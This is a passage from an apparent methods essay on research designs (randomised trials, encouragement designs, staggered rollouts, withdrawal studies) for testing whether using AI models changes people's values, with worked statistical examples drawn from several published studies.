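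The small-talk scenes don't rule out regression to the mean by themselves, because their average mixes high first ratings, which tend to fall, with low ones, which tend to rise. The paper reports that further analyses excluded it. People remember a rating they gave five minutes earlier, so the correlation between the first rating and the one straight after the conversation was probably well above 0.6. Memory has less effect after two weeks. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign the direction of the argument for every participant.

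Even if the whole effect is real, it shows what a chatbot can do when built to steer people. People use ordinary assistants mostly for practical tasks, and those assistants have no instruction to change a rating. The chatbot in the experiment also pushed strict people towards leniency and lenient people towards strictness. If everyday assistants did the same, users would become more alike, but their average might not change. AI would have to push most people the same way to create a difference in average values between heavy and light users.

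### Political leanings after ordinary tasks

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) studied a more ordinary kind of use and measured political leanings. They surveyed 1,041 British adults of working age in July 2023, all of whom had ChatGPT accounts, though only 30% used theirs weekly. They encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT for three tasks: improving an email, judging two opposing texts and answering questions about a difficult passage. They told the other 537 not to use it. Afterwards, the ChatGPT group placed itself further to the left on a scale from 0 to 10.

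Haslberger and colleagues doubt that half an hour of office work changed anyone's ideology. Participants in the ChatGPT group had just expressed more support for government training schemes and similar policies, and may then have described themselves as more left-wing to be consistent. Nobody asked the participants again later, so the study can't show whether the difference lasted.

Another possible explanation is that some people may have let ChatGPT answer the political questions for them. Haslberger and colleagues judged that it had probably written 37 of the answers to the survey's final, open question in the group that used it, compared with one in the other group. If 7% of the group let it answer the political questions, and its answers were 3 points further left than their own would have been, the group's average would move 0.2 points to the left even if nobody's politics had changed.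 Any experiment on AI and values should guard against this. Asking the value questions on another day, with the assistant closed, would reduce the risk.

### When every group uses AI

In *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model that had access to their earlier conversations, one that had access to their answers to a long questionnaire, or one with no personal information. Closeness to the model rose by about 0.15 points a session, and ratings of its competence and usefulness rose by about 0.14. The increases were similar in all three groups, and the researchers attribute them to repeated exposure.

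The random assignment supports the narrower conclusion that personalisation made little difference to those increases. Because all three groups used AI, it can't show what caused the changes they shared. Exposure is the obvious explanation for the change in closeness to the model, and a non-user could hardly answer a question about that. The lack of a non-user group is a more serious problem for outcomes that can also be measured in people who don't use AI. After the five days, people in two of the groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, but they had also spent that time thinking about strained relationships and personal boundaries, which might make anyone warier of other people.

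Suppose comfort with asking friends falls by 0.3 points among AI users, and by 0.2 among people who write about the same topics in a private diary. AI would then account for only 0.1 points of the fall. Similarly, if a value score rose in every group, only the extra rise among AI users could be attributed to AI, because people may answer a questionnaire differently the second time, or the week's news may affect them all. The analysis also covers only people who finished all five sessions, and those who were tiring of the model may have dropped out.

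In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games as a comparison, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company after one and two weeks, but not after three. Some people attributed human qualities even to the word games, so researchers studying Replika alone could have mistaken a general habit for a response to AI.

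The study found no effect on loneliness, but it could easily have missed a small one. With 155 people completing the study, a simple comparison of final scores would reliably detect a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. It would usually miss one of 0.10, the size that Zhao and colleagues found.

### Encouraging people to use AI more

Researchers can't easily force people to use AI heavily for a year, or forbid it. They can make use more likely for a random half of a sample, for example by giving them a free subscription. This is an encouragement design. Suppose the people who receive the subscription use AI for 2 more hours a week than the others on average, and later score 0.10 standard deviations higher on independence. The estimated effect is

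effect per weekly hour = difference in the value / difference in use = 0.10 / 2 = 0.05

The calculation compares everyone offered a subscription, including people who never use it, with everyone not offered one. Comparing users with non-users would bring back self-selection, because people choose whether to use AI.

The estimate describes only the people whose use the offer changed. Out of every 100 people, perhaps 30 would use AI heavily anyway, 30 would ignore the offer, and 40 would use AI for 5 more hours a week because of it, which gives the average increase of 2 hours. All of the change in values comes from those 40, so their scores must have risen by an average of 0.25 to move the overall average by 0.10, and 0.25 divided by 5 is again 0.05. These 40 may be people who were curious about AI but unwilling to pay. The estimate does not cover the 30 who would use AI heavily anyway, although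 they are the heavy users in the usage gradient.

The division also requires that the subscription affects values only through AI use. A training course would be a riskier encouragement, because a course that praises initiative could make people value independence even if they never used an assistant. Giving the comparison group an equally attractive gift, such as a music subscription, helps rule out gratitude as the explanation. The offer also should not lead anybody to use AI less. The 0.05 figure is an average over the extra hours, so multiplying it by 20 would only give a guess at the effect of 20 hours a week.

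A study needs many more participants when the encouragement only weakly changes their AI use. Detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations four times in five takes about 1,570 people in each group. If the subscription added only half an hour of use a week, the same effect per hour would produce a difference of 0.025, which would take about 25,000 people in each group to detect as reliably. If the study also measures values beforehand, and the earlier and later scores correlate at .7, adjusting for the earlier scores roughly halves both sample sizes.

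### Outages, bans and staggered rollouts

Some events change people's AI use for reasons unrelated to their values, and researchers can treat such an event much like an encouragement. Suppose a country blocks a popular assistant for a month, and average use there falls only from 5 hours a week to 3 because some people get around the block. If value scores fall by 0.04 standard deviations compared with a similar country, the estimated effect is 0.02 standard deviations per weekly hour of use, and it applies to the people who obeyed the ban. But the ban may also start a public argument about freedom and authority, which could change people's answers about both.

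An outage is less political, but it usually lasts only hours. Researchers could use one to see whether people ask a colleague for help when the assistant is down, but people's lasting priorities are unlikely to change in that time.

Workplace rollouts look more promising for studying values because they can last for months. A firm with 20 offices might give its assistant to ten of them in January and the other ten in July. Researchers could survey everyone in December and again in June, when only the first ten offices have had it. If the firm chose the order at random, this is a randomised experiment. If enthusiastic managers volunteered to go first, their staff may already have been growing more ambitious, and the researchers would need several earlier surveys to check.

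Colleagues also resemble one another and experience the same events, so 1,000 employees in 20 offices provide less information than 1,000 unconnected people. If 5% of the variation in a value lies between offices, the sample provides about as much information as 290 unconnected people. Many small offices are therefore better than a few large ones. Staff in the July offices may also use chatbots on their own phones while they wait, so researchers need to measure use in both groups instead of assuming that the rollout created a difference.

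### How much of a gap is selection?

Suppose a survey finds that heavy users score 0.30 standard deviations higher than light users on some value, and an experiment finds that AI raises the score by 0.10. The obvious next step is to call the remaining 0.20 selection. The satisfaction table above shows when this works:

observed gap = effect of AI on heavy users + difference that would exist without their heavy use

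The subtraction therefore has to use the effect on heavy users. An experiment that encourages light users to use AI more may produce a different estimate, just as the effect of an AI partner was 0.52 for one kind of person and 1.22 for the other.

The change in AI use in the experiment must also match the difference between the survey's groups in size and duration. If the heavy users have used AI for an extra 10 hours a week for two years, a trial that adds 5 hours a week for a month is a poor match. An effect of 0.10 after the first month might grow to 0.30 after two years, in which case selection would explain none of the difference between the survey's groups. Both studies must use the same value questions in similar populations.

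Even when the experiment and the survey match in every respect, the estimate of selection is imprecise. If the observed gap is 0.30 and the margin of error for the experimental effect runs from 0.01 to 0.19, as in Zhao and colleagues' trial, selection accounts for between 0.11 and 0.29, before allowing for error in the survey. The estimate can also be negative. With an observed gap of 0.05 and an effect of 0.10, selection would be −0.05, meaning that heavy users started out lower and ended up higher because of their AI use.

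The remainder would also mix stable selection with shifting-value selection, which only surveys from before heavy use began could separate.

### Why stopping may not undo a change

Taking AI away from people for a short time can reasonably test whether it made them lonelier, since company can return within days. It may be a poor test of whether AI changed their values, which may not change back so quickly. A student who has spent two years learning to make her own decisions with an assistant's help won't necessarily start deferring to her parents because she loses access to it for two weeks.

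| What AI does to a value | Non-users start | Heavy users stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No change | No change |
| Changes it only while use continues | Change | Change back |
| Changes it for good | Change | No change |

If heavy users stop using AI and their values stay the same, AI may have had no effect on those values or may have changed them permanently. A researcher who interpreted this as zero effect and subtracted it from a gap of 0.30 would attribute the entire gap to selection, which would be completely wrong in the case shown in the last row.

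A short break can also miss effects that take time to appear. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, the 14-day group felt more competent and autonomous than the one-day group two weeks after the experiment, but not at its end. (Both are measures of well-being, not values.)

Experiments in which people start using AI avoid the ambiguity about lasting change, but they need people who don't yet use it. That group is shrinking, and its members may be avoiding AI because of their values. A practical compromise is to work with employers or schools that are about to introduce an assistant, survey everyone first, and delay access for a random half. Some people will already use chatbots at home, and recording when they began would let researchers analyze first-time users separately.
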